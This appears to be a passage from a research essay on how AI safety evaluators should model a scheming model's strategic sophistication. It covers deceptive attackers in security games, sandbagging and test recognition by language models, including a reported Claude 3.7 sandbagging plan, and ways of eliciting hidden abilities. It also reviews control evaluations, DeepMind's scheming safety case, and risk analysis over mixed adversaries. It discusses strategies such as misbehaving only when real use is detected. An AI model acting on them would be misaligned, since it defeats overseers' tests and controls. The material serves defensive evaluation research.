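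In a zero-sum game, they proved, this kind of imitation never pays. The defender's best plan against any false λ is the one that keeps the attacker's average as low as possible. Against any given defence, an attacker who chooses noisily earns no more than one who best-responds. Therefore

lowest average the defender can impose on a noisy attacker ≤ lowest average she can impose on a perfect one

and the right-hand side is what the attacker earns by being honest.

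The proof depends on the attacker keeping up the false λ. Suppose an attack is worth 3 at gate A and 1 at gate B if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender guards gate A 75% of the time against an honest attacker and loses 0.75 on average. If the attacker seems to choose at random, she guards gate A all the time, and the attacker averages only 0.5. But if the attacker then switches to gate B every time, each attack gains 1. Feigning weakness can therefore benefit the attacker even in a zero-sum game, if the attacker can stop feigning once the defence is in place.

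The defender's possible losses also depend on whether the attacker keeps up the pretence. While it sticks to the false λ, the defender's model of its behaviour is accurate, so her plan does at least as well as her maximin strategy, which guarantees −15.2 in the two-target game. Once the attacker drops the pretence, she can do worse, as the −20 in the table shows. An AI model that behaved differently in tests and in real work would be this more dangerous kind of attacker.

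### A few false attacks among many honest ones

*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies an attacker who eventually drops the pretence and who controls only part of the data. Rangers usually can't tell whose snare they have found, so they fit a single λ to all the poachers together. In the model, one perfectly rational poacher misleads the rangers while they are learning and best-responds afterwards. The other poachers are honest and choose noisily.

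In the simulations, the defender tried five random defences and saw 50 honest attacks on each, plus the deceiver's. Nguyen, Sinha and He averaged each result over more than 3,000 games. The skilled attacker earned significantly more by deceiving than by being honest, and the defender did significantly worse. The estimated λ rose with the skilled attacker's share of the data when that attacker was honest, as it should, but could end up very low when the attacker was deceptive. The deceiver did best when it had a large share of the data and the other attackers were careless, so that their attacks contained little evidence of skill.

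A small share of the data can have a large effect because of how analysts estimate λ. In the earlier example with options worth 6, 4 and 1, 100 choices with an average gain of 5.56 gave an estimate of 0.76. If a deceiver adds 25 choices of the worst option, a fifth of the new total, the average falls to 4.65 and the estimate to 0.26. The defender then expects attackers to pick the best option 54% of the time instead of 81%. Developers who pool incident records from several models could make the same mistake as the rangers.

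Defenders often update their plans more than once. In *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022), the defender fits a new model and makes a new plan in every round, so an attacker who feigns weakness passes up good targets throughout the game. Feigning weakness still usually left the attacker better off than playing honestly. In four-round games with 12 targets, a deceptive attacker who knew that the defender was fitting a quantal response model averaged a utility of 1.03 per round, compared with 0.03 for an honest attacker.

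The attacker didn't need to know exactly how the defender learned. An attacker who wrongly assumed quantal response still averaged 0.41 against a defender who used the weighted-sum model described earlier, and 0.20 against one who used SHARP. Deception backfired in some games when the attacker assumed SHARP, the most complicated of the three models, and the defender used quantal response. The gain per round was also smaller over eight rounds than over four. Nguyen and Sinha explain that later attacks have less influence on what the defender learns, while playing badly continues to hurt the attacker.

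### A rule fixed in advance

An attacker may also be unsure what value of λ the defender will estimate, for example because rangers find only some of the snares. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) assumes that the defender's estimate can fall anywhere within a distance δ of the λ that the attacker imitates, and that the attacker picks the false λ with the best worst-case result. In simulations, deception still raised the attacker's average payoff by 61%, and uncertainty reduced the deceptive attacker's payoff by only about 4%.

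Their counter-measure is for the defender to fix a rule in advance that says which defence she will use for each possible estimate. The attacker then takes the rule into account when deciding which λ to fake, so the defender can design the rule to make a relatively harmless lie the most profitable one. There are infinitely many possible estimates, but Nguyen and Yadav proved that the best rule needs at most two defences:

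- If the estimate is no higher than λ* + δ, she uses a defence x*.
- If the estimate is higher, she uses the defence that would leave the most skilled attacker she considers possible with the lowest payoff.

The defence for high estimates works as a threat. The defender chooses the defence x* and the attacker's λ* that together give her the best result, provided that the attacker earns at least as much as the most skilled attacker would under the threatened defence. The attacker then does best by imitating λ*. All the defender needs to know about her estimate is that it is within δ of the λ the attacker is imitating.

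In the paper's example, one guard protects three targets, δ is 0.25 and the highest λ the attacker can imitate is 3. If the estimate is 0.25 or less, the guard stays at target 2. If it is higher, the guard spends 34% of the time at target 1, 20% at target 2 and 46% at target 3. An attacker who chooses at random averages 1.0 under the first plan. Imitating any higher λ risks the second plan, under which the attacker averages at most 0.33, so the cautious attacker chooses at random. In the two-target game from the previous table, if the attacker could be a perfect chooser, the defender's best rule is to leave the guard at target 1 whatever the estimate. The attacker then gains nothing by pretending, and the defender gets 10.

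If there is no upper limit on the attacker's λ, the rule gives the defender at least as much as she would get against an honest, perfect attacker, because planning for a perfect attacker is one of the options she considers when choosing the rule. But the comparison assumes that a perfect attacker breaks ties in her favour, which can make a plan look better than it is. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker keeps imitating λ*. In the three-target example, an attacker who chose at random until the guard had settled at target 2 could then attack target 3 every time and get 3 instead of 1. A developer who adopted a rule like this for an AI model would therefore need to check that the lenient option was also acceptable against a skilled adversary.

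### Lying about what the attacker wants

An attacker can hide its aims instead of its skill. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), the defender knows that the attacker best-responds but must learn the attacker's payoffs by trying different defences and watching the responses. The attacker responds as if it had other payoffs.

In one example, a defender with one guard loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either of two targets. Success is worth 3 to the attacker at target A and 1 at target B, and failure is worth 0. If the attacker is honest, the defender guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, which makes the two targets equally attractive. Under the usual assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it attacks A, and the defender averages −0.25 and the attacker 0.75. If the attacker behaves as if A were also worth only 1,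 the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A, but now it averages 1.5 and the defender averages −0.5.

The half-and-half plan is the defender's maximin strategy, which she could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any payoffs always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play maximin. Whatever payoffs the attacker fakes, the defender chooses a plan that she expects to give her at least her maximin result. She must therefore protect the target she expects the attacker to choose well enough to secure that result, which sets a minimum level of protection at the target it attacks. If the maximin strategy partly protects every target, each one has exactly this minimum, and the attacker can take whichever it really prefers. The attacker can usually get the defender to play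 maximin by pretending that the game is zero-sum.

The defender can remove the incentive for this lie by guarding B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who really had the fake payoffs would then choose B, so the deceiver must either attack B too, for an average of about 0.5, or reveal the lie by attacking A. Honesty would have given it 0.75, so it no longer gains by lying. Gan and colleagues developed this idea into a method for finding the best rule for the defender to commit to when she can list the attacker's possible payoffs. Under that rule, every type of attacker does best by being honest.

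How much the defender loses to manipulation depends on which lies are believable. In randomly generated games, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When Gan and colleagues added a zero-sum attacker to the list of possible types, the loss became large, and the best rule recovered much of it. Developers would probably have to include that type for an AI model, because they can't rule out that a scheming model simply wants to do harm. These results leave out losses during the learning period and assume the attacker never abandons its false payoffs.

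### Models that hold back in tests

In AI, feigned weakness is called sandbagging, which means that a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model has an obvious reason to sandbag if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it or train the ability away. Sandbagging would undermine any safety argument based on the model's inability to do harm.

Kovařík and colleagues describe an early case in which Claude 3.7 was tested with documentation stating that high performance in biology would prevent deployment. The model planned to sandbag by giving enough wrong answers to stay below a 50% threshold, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct answers. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if it hadn't thought its ethics were being tested.

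Most experiments on sandbagging use models that researchers have told or trained to do it. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers usually either give a model an incentive and an instruction to underperform, or train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the model's goal is to help as many users as possible, and its instructions say that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to modifications that prevent this. The researchers then give it harmless tasks, with and without a note that presents them as part of such a test. A model that sandbags does worse on the same tasks when the note is there.

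These experiments show that models can sandbag, but they are poor evidence of how often models would do so without being told to. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can also use the experiments to check methods for recovering hidden ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that wants to hold back only in tests has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, three frontier models gave an average probability of more than 83% that a transcript came from a test.

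A model that can recognise a test when asked might not notice one while working. Researchers therefore also look at what models write unprompted and at their internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity that suggested test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

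The effect of a model's awareness of being tested on its behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that changed this awareness by altering either the model's internal activity or its written reasoning. In some, safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

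Training against scheming can make test results even harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that such training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Models can also mistake real work for a test, as in the cybersecurity incidents described earlier.

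Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should design tests on the assumption that a model may understand its situation and respond strategically. The argument doesn't require a model to have conscious intentions. Volkswagen's diesel cars had none, but their software made emissions tests misleading by detecting them and temporarily switching to a low-emission mode. If a model can always tell tests from real work and its goals concern only real work, its test results don't set an upper limit on its ability, but they still set a lower limit because it can't display a skill it lacks.

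Even occasional recognition of real work can make tests useless. Suppose a model usually can't tell tests from real tasks, but one real task in a thousand contains something that could never appear in a test. The model can misbehave only when it sees such a sign. It then passes every test, however many developers run, and misbehaves about ten times in 10,000 real tasks. If the signs instead appear only in some tests, their absence suggests real work, and the model's best strategy may be to misbehave whenever it sees none. Developers can then catch it in tests that contain no sign, and running more tests may help.

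Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence that models behave strategically before redesigning tests. They say that successful scheming might leave no such evidence, at least at first, and that solutions may take time to develop.

### Training a model to show what it can do

The usual response to suspected sandbagging is elicitation, which means using prompting, tooling or training to bring out a model's full ability. Redwood Research recommends training the model on the kind of task being tested, with demonstrations of good work and reinforcement learning, and then testing it on new examples. Each training step makes successful answers more likely, which directly counteracts sandbagging. A model that already has the skill may need very little training. In experiments on password-locked models, a small number of correct demonstrations recovered the hidden ability.

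Training can still leave the estimate of a model's ability too low. The trainers have to recognise good performance, which is hard if the task is to write a flaw that nobody notices. They also need good demonstrations, or a gradual path from the model's current performance to the best it can do. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. If a model makes a serious attempt once in a million tries, a training run of 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of containing at least one to reward.

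The estimate can also be too high, because training may teach the skill it is supposed to measure. If a model's score rises from 20% to 80%, the model may have been hiding the ability or may have just learned it. To reduce this problem, evaluators need varied tasks, so that the model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns, and must keep training and test examples separate. A sharp rise after a few demonstrations suggests hidden ability, unless the skill depends on a single trick that those demonstrations could teach.

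Strategic skills are especially hard to measure this way. A model can easily learn to act with a probability of 0.01%, so training will probably succeed whether or not the model could do this before. Defeating a set of safeguards may take only a few insights, and once the model has learned them, evaluators may have no new ones left to test. Shlegeris suggests testing similar but less dangerous skills, or looking at how performance changes as models become more capable. But he doubts that these methods can currently justify much confidence.

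If the aim is to avoid underestimating an adversary, teaching it too much is safer than teaching it too little. Teaching it too much makes the red team stronger than the real model, and the main downside is unnecessary caution. The error is more harmful if developers deploy the trained copy, since it may have a dangerous skill that the original lacked.

### What a developer can do that a ranger cannot

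Developers who set safeguards according to how skilled a model appears in tests are in a similar position to the defenders in these games, because the model controls how skilled it appears. The game between a model and its developers is probably general-sum, so the proof that imitation never benefits the imitator in a zero-sum game offers little reassurance.

But looking weak can be riskier for a model than for a poacher, because developers may shelve or retrain a model that seems incompetent, while a poacher who seems careless can keep poaching. A scheming model would therefore want to look good at its job and bad at sabotage. This may be hard to keep up when both depend on the same skills, as when the job is finding subtle bugs and the sabotage is writing them. Copies of the model with no shared memory would also have to hold back consistently enough for their results to agree.

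The developers' main advantage is that they can run a model from the same starting point thousands of times, train a copy to try harder, and inspect its internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) took eleven password-locked models and set one component of each model's internal activity to roughly the level it has when the model answers honestly. This closed between 94% and 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as retraining did. An intervention developed with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so evaluators may be able to look for sandbagging without using dangerous questions.

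The intervention transferred less well between different causes of sandbagging. Le and colleagues found that instructions, training on examples and reinforcement learning each produced a different internal pattern. Nobody knows which of these patterns, if any, would appear in a model that started sandbagging on its own. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that interventions like these require access to the model's parameters, and that knowing how they work could help someone train a model to resist them. Outside evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot use these interventions.

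Experimenters who build a password-locked model know its score with the password, so they can tell when they have recovered all of the hidden ability. A developer who trains an ordinary model and sees its score rise from 20% to 25% has no such figure, so they can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or is still hiding ability.

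## Ways to set the assumption and when to revise it

Evaluators who can't tell whether a model has shown its full ability still have to decide how strong an adversary to test against. They can assume a strong strategist by default, match the adversary to the ability they have measured, or assign probabilities to several kinds of adversary and plan for the mixture. Whichever they choose, they will need to revisit it as models improve.

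### Assuming a strong strategist by default

Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, first argues that the strong assumptions are plausible. A model may have read news reports and published papers about its developer's safeguards. The developer may also train it on facts about the company so that it can do its work, just as employees learn them. A capable model could also guess some of the safeguards by considering what a sensible developer would choose.

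The assumptions are also hard to test without teaching the model the relevant skills, and easy to dismiss with arguments. If developers may count a model's weaknesses in their favour, they can deliberately build a misleading argument or accidentally select the few weak experiments that looked reassuring. If a developer runs 20 independent experiments, each with a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that the model lacks some skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so.

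A developer could also underestimate the chance that all seven assumptions on Shlegeris's list are true by multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. If each is 50% likely, multiplying gives 1 in 128. But a very capable model would probably satisfy several at once, and if the seven were always either all true or all false, the chance would be 50%.

Assuming strong strategic sophistication by default avoids these arguments and gives regulators a test simple enough to write into a rule. This was a large part of why the approach originally appealed to Shlegeris. By January 2025, however, he doubted that companies would accept such a demanding standard and thought only about half of control research should use the strong assumptions.

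He compares them to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A former American security official told the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that his centre routinely assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Shlegeris points out that developers may have far more control over what their models learn than the United States had over what reached the Kremlin. The parallel is also limited because Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the enemy knows, not how skilled it is. Most modern ciphers are secure only against an enemy with limited computing power, and designers choose keys long enough to leave a margin for faster computers. Cryptography is therefore a better precedent for assuming that a model knows the safeguards than for assuming that it is a perfect strategist.

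Shlegeris concedes that strong assumptions will lead evaluators to undervalue safeguards that are easy to add but rely on a weakness in the model. A safeguard that works only if copies of a model fail to coordinate gets no credit in a test that assumes perfect coordination, even if it would stop most real schemers. He would spend most of the effort on evaluations with strong assumptions, then use judgement to give such safeguards extra weight. This is less risky than the earlier choice between defences X and Y, because the developer can add the easy safeguard without giving up a stronger one.

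Another drawback is that the best strategy may be one no model could work out. *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats* needed a complicated numerical method, run on graphics processors, to find the adversary's best rate of attack. Shlegeris finds it basically absurd to suppose a model could do this in its head. He still assumes the best available strategy because he knows of no alternative that is nearly as principled.

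The model may not need the exact answer, though. In the coding-assistant example from Kovařík and colleagues, the best rate of misbehaviour for the assistant was 1 in 1,001. Misbehaving half as often would still get it 82% of the best result, and misbehaving twice as often would get it 74%, so a rough guess is dangerous enough in that game. The objection is stronger where a small error would ruin the plan. Evaluators can check which case applies by scoring strategies close to the best one.

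### Matching the adversary to measured ability

*How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, April 2025) proposes that evaluators match the red team's permitted actions to the model's measured abilities, so that safeguards are less burdensome while models are still limited. The AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents*, acknowledges that evaluators still need detailed justifications for the tests they match to each set of abilities.

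Google DeepMind made a bolder argument from measured ability in 2025, when it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. It presented this as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reasoning has two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
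- In tests, the model lacked at least one of these.

DeepMind defended the high bar for stealth by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill to do so.

This approach is attractive because a developer can test abilities without having to prove anything about a model's aims and, if the argument holds, may not need expensive safeguards against scheming. DeepMind also published its tests and listed many possible objections itself.

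Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months trying to break DeepMind's safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). DeepMind had presented it as an argument about what the model couldn't do, but they found that it depended on how well people would oversee the model. They wrote that "Oversight is assumed, not evidenced," and asked for evidence of how well reviewers and monitoring systems perform when something is trying to get past them, and that the layers of oversight do not all fail together.

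They also asked DeepMind either to lower the threshold for stealth or to make a stronger case for oversight, because models act faster than people and may have many more opportunities. Suppose a highly skilled employee has a 50% chance of getting one act of sabotage past reviewers. If 100 copies of a model each made one independent attempt at the same moment, each would need only a 0.7% chance of success for a 50% chance that at least one succeeded. The failures would probably expose the model, but too late if a single success did the damage.

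Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as evidence that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents show that one bad change can pass through ordinary controls. They are weaker evidence about scheming, since nobody was trying to evade detection, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use to define severe economic harm.

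DeepMind ran many tests, but they covered a narrow range. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In another test, models swayed people's decisions without being noticed 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers judged the evidence moderate for the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, and weak for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model alone, while a working system also has tools, memory and information in its instructions.

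Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both stealth and awareness, rather than just one of them. A model with stealth but little awareness might find what it needed to know in its instructions, and one with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. This change makes the argument much harder to support. Suppose the evidence on each ability has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The argument then fails 1% of the time if a model needs both abilities to cause harm, and 19% of the time if either is enough. A sandbagging model could make both sets of tests wrong at once, and then the argument would fail 10% of the time even if harm requires both abilities.

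The reviewers held the case to a high standard, judging it as if it supported a deployment, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to approve one or had published it as research. They note that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of about one in a billion. Demonstrating that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion tests without a failure. No control evaluation could meet that standard either, so the reviewers' specific criticisms about oversight, thresholds and the range of tests are more useful.

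Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also based its argument partly on the model's limited abilities, including Claude Opus 4's weak deception on complex tasks. It was more open about the uncertainty. For each main claim, it considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence, and it warned that Anthropic was not highly confident that it had elicited the model's full ability at sabotage and deception.

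### Putting probabilities on several adversaries

A developer can plan for a mixture of possible levels of sophistication if assuming a perfect strategist seems too pessimistic and relying on a measured level seems too uncertain. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to do this for problems such as counterterrorism. Taking one side's point of view, the analyst writes down what she believes about her opponent, works out what such an opponent would do, and picks the action with the best average result. Analysts who look for an equilibrium usually assume that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, but this method doesn't require that assumption.

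*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) uses an auction for a rare book to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A bidder may not know the book's condition, its value to her rival, or how the rival decides what to bid. Assumptions about strategic sophistication concern the third kind. She might give equal probabilities to a rival who bids without thinking about her, one who reasons a single step ahead, and one who plays an equilibrium strategy.

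An invented example shows how the method uses level-k. A developer can thoroughly review only one of two kinds of work, A or B, and the model can't see which. Sabotage in unreviewed work does 10 units of harm in A and 6 in B, and review stops it. The developer thinks that successful sabotage in B is worth 6 to the model. It is less sure about A, and considers every value from 4 to 12 equally likely. It forecasts what the model would do at each level:

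- A level-0 model picks A or B at random.
- A level-1 model expects the developer to review one of them at random, so it attacks whichever it values more. A is worth more than B over three-quarters of the range from 4 to 12, so the developer forecasts an attack on A 75% of the time.
- A level-2 model expects a developer who thinks that the model attacks at random. That developer would review A, where an attack does more harm, so the model attacks B.

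The developer then gives these levels probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The chance of an attack on A is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.475

which leaves 0.525 for B. Reviewing A results in an expected harm of 0.525 × 6 = 3.15, and reviewing B in 0.475 × 10 = 4.75, so the developer reviews A.

The maximin strategy is to review A 62.5% of the time, which holds the expected harm to 3.75 whatever the model does. Relying on the developer's forecast instead reduces the harm by 0.6 on average, but the harm is 6 if the model is at level 2. If the other two levels keep their relative shares, relying on the forecast is better only while the chance of a level-2 model is below about 45%.

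Real problems have many more unknowns, so analysts use a computer to draw thousands of sets of values from their beliefs, find the opponent's best action for each set, and count how often each action is best. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) describes the aim as thinking one level deeper than the opponent. Each further level requires beliefs about beliefs, such as what the model thinks the developer thinks the model wants. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the analyst has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution for the rest.

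If the model can see the safeguards, the developer no longer has to assume a level of strategic sophistication, but still has to forecast the model's goals and how often it makes mistakes.

A developer can also use probabilities to compare adversaries that differ in skill. The next table gives figures for another invented model, all on the assumption that it is scheming.

| Type of adversary | Probability | Chance that it causes serious harm | Contribution to the total |
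|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 85% | 0.1% | 0.085% |
| Competent | 12% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Strong strategist | 3% | 30% | 0.9% |

The overall chance of serious harm is about 1.1%. The strong strategist is only 3% likely but accounts for 81% of that chance. A developer that tested only against the most likely type would report 0.1%, less than a tenth of the overall figure.

The table also helps in choosing safeguards. One that stopped every careless schemer would remove 8% of the expected harm, while one that cut the strong strategist's chance from 30% to 20% would remove 27%. The first might still be worth having if it took very little money or effort. Crediting such safeguards by the harm they remove is less arbitrary than giving them extra weight by judgement, as Shlegeris does.

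The total depends mostly on the probability of the strong strategist, which is the hardest to estimate. If the strong strategist is 1% likely and the careless type takes up the difference, the total falls to 0.5%. If it is 10% likely, the total is 3.2%. Ordinary tests may not narrow this range much, because a strong strategist could behave like the careless type during testing.

Banks and colleagues argue that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because opponents are often less ruthless or calculating than it assumes. That is a good reason for a defender with records of many past opponents to use probabilities. A developer that invents the 3% has much less reason to trust the answer. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* partly addresses this problem by applying robust optimisation to the level-k version, looking for plans that still work when the inputs are wrong.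 In the example, a developer could require a defence to be acceptable at both 3% and 10%.

A developer can also combine the approaches by first rejecting any set of safeguards that would allow a strong strategist that knew them to cause unacceptable harm, then using probabilities to choose among the rest. Errors in the probabilities would then affect cost and the amount of moderate harm, but they couldn't justify safeguards that fail against the strong strategist. If no affordable set passes the first step and the developer relies on the probabilities to go ahead anyway, it should say so openly.

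### How quickly a measurement ages

A developer that relies on measured ability, or uses it to set probabilities, is relying on a figure that goes out of date. If METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months continues to hold, the growth after t months is

2^(t / 3.6)

| Time since the measurement | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | 2.2-fold |
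| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |

DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors for four months, but at the current rate the horizon would more than double in that time. Barrett and colleagues criticised the limit for not depending on anything measurable. They added that planning, situational awareness and understanding other minds make a product more useful, so a developer will be working to improve the abilities its argument assumes the model lacks. The tendency to scheme, like the ability, can also change between generations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found notably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

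The growth figures describe the best new models. A released model doesn't become a better planner just because time passes, although new tools, more memory or a larger token allowance can make it more capable.

To set a retest date, a developer needs to know how far its safeguards can stretch. Suppose it has evidence that they would hold against models with time horizons of up to 40 hours, and its current model measures 10 hours. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings, which lasts 7.2 months. If testing takes one month and strengthening the safeguards takes two, the next round of tests must begin within 4.2 months. In general,

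latest start of the next test = 3.6 × log₂(margin) − months needed to test and respond

Measurement errors can greatly shorten the time the margin lasts. An error by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggested was possible, could mean that the 10-hour model really has a horizon of 23 hours. The margin would then last only 2.9 months. The developer needs three months to strengthen the safeguards, so it should start at once. A faster trend would also shorten the margin. If horizons doubled every three months, the original fourfold margin would last six months instead of 7.2.

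The same arithmetic gives the level at which a test result should prompt action. A developer that tests every six months should act when a model reaches about a third of the level the developer's safeguards can handle, and one that tests once a year should act at a tenth. Developers need to set both figures lower still to allow for the time they take to respond.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses such a buffer for several severe risks. The company sets alert thresholds meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the buffer, it may test more often or move the thresholds. It also checks further-trained versions of a model for material changes in ability. The April 2026 edition added a capability level for stealth and situational awareness.

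A margin based on a smooth trend would not protect a developer against a sudden jump, and strategic skill may not grow at the same rate as the ability to finish ordinary tasks. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing at regular steps in general capability, for example as training uses more computing power, instead of relying only on dates. Evaluators could then check whether scores rise as expected. If a larger model scored no higher than a smaller one, they would have a reason to look for sandbagging.

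Some events should lead a developer to reconsider the assumed adversary before the scheduled date:

- The model receives further training, or the developer replaces it with a new one.
- The model gains tools, memory, computing time or access to documents about the safeguards.
- The developer runs many more copies or gives them more important work.
- In testing or real use, a model plans further, hides something better or coordinates more closely than the evaluation assumed.
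- Overseers lose a source of evidence. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

Test results set only a lower limit on a model's ability, so developers should require less evidence to raise the assumed level of sophistication than to lower it. A developer assuming a weaker adversary needs evidence the model couldn't easily have faked, such as its scores after thorough elicitation.

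### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can't compare or update evaluators' results without knowing how each evaluator set the adversary's depth, planning, consistency and noise, as the case with ten kinds of task showed.

| Setting | What to state | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | What the adversary knows about the safeguards, what it must predict, and how many steps it reasons from which starting point | Knows every safeguard and the audit rate, but not which tasks reviewers will audit; best-responds to that rate |
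| Planning | The longest plan tested, how reliably the model completed it, and whether plans could continue across sessions | Plans of up to eight hours in one session, completed 60% of the time; no memory between sessions |
| Consistency | How often the adversary pursues its aim, whether copies coordinate, and whether slips occur together | Always pursues its aim; all copies follow one plan; slips recorded for each run |
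| Noise | Whether the adversary always takes its best option and, if not, the error model, the payoffs and the list of options | Best option always, with a second result for λ = 2 on payoffs from 0 to 10 |

For each entry, evaluators should also say whether they assumed the value or measured it. The eight-hour plan in the table might be the longest the model could manage, or just the longest the evaluators had time to test. Under noise, they should report the sampling temperature and how they counted missing or cut-off answers, since the scoring program in the language-model games recorded empty answers as moves.

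The report should also give evidence that the red team was at least as strong as the model. To help judge this, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends testing whether the model can reason in disguised language, coordinate with other models and pursue consistent misaligned goals in different contexts. An evaluator who lacks evidence of the red team's relative strength should say that the measured success rate may be an underestimate.

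Barrett and colleagues want developers to identify the exact version of the model and the tools it had, explain how they chose each threshold, and describe what they did about sandbagging. They also want developers to say which parts of the argument are weakest, what evidence would overturn it, and what changes to the model or its use would invalidate it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the key assumptions in its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, so at least one large developer already sets out some of this in one place.

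Evaluators could report two results instead of a single headline figure, one for a best-responding adversary that knows the safeguards and one for the adversary they consider most realistic. They could also give the date by which they will test again. If the safeguards are acceptable only against the second adversary, the report should name the weakness in that adversary that explains the difference and give the evidence that the model has it.
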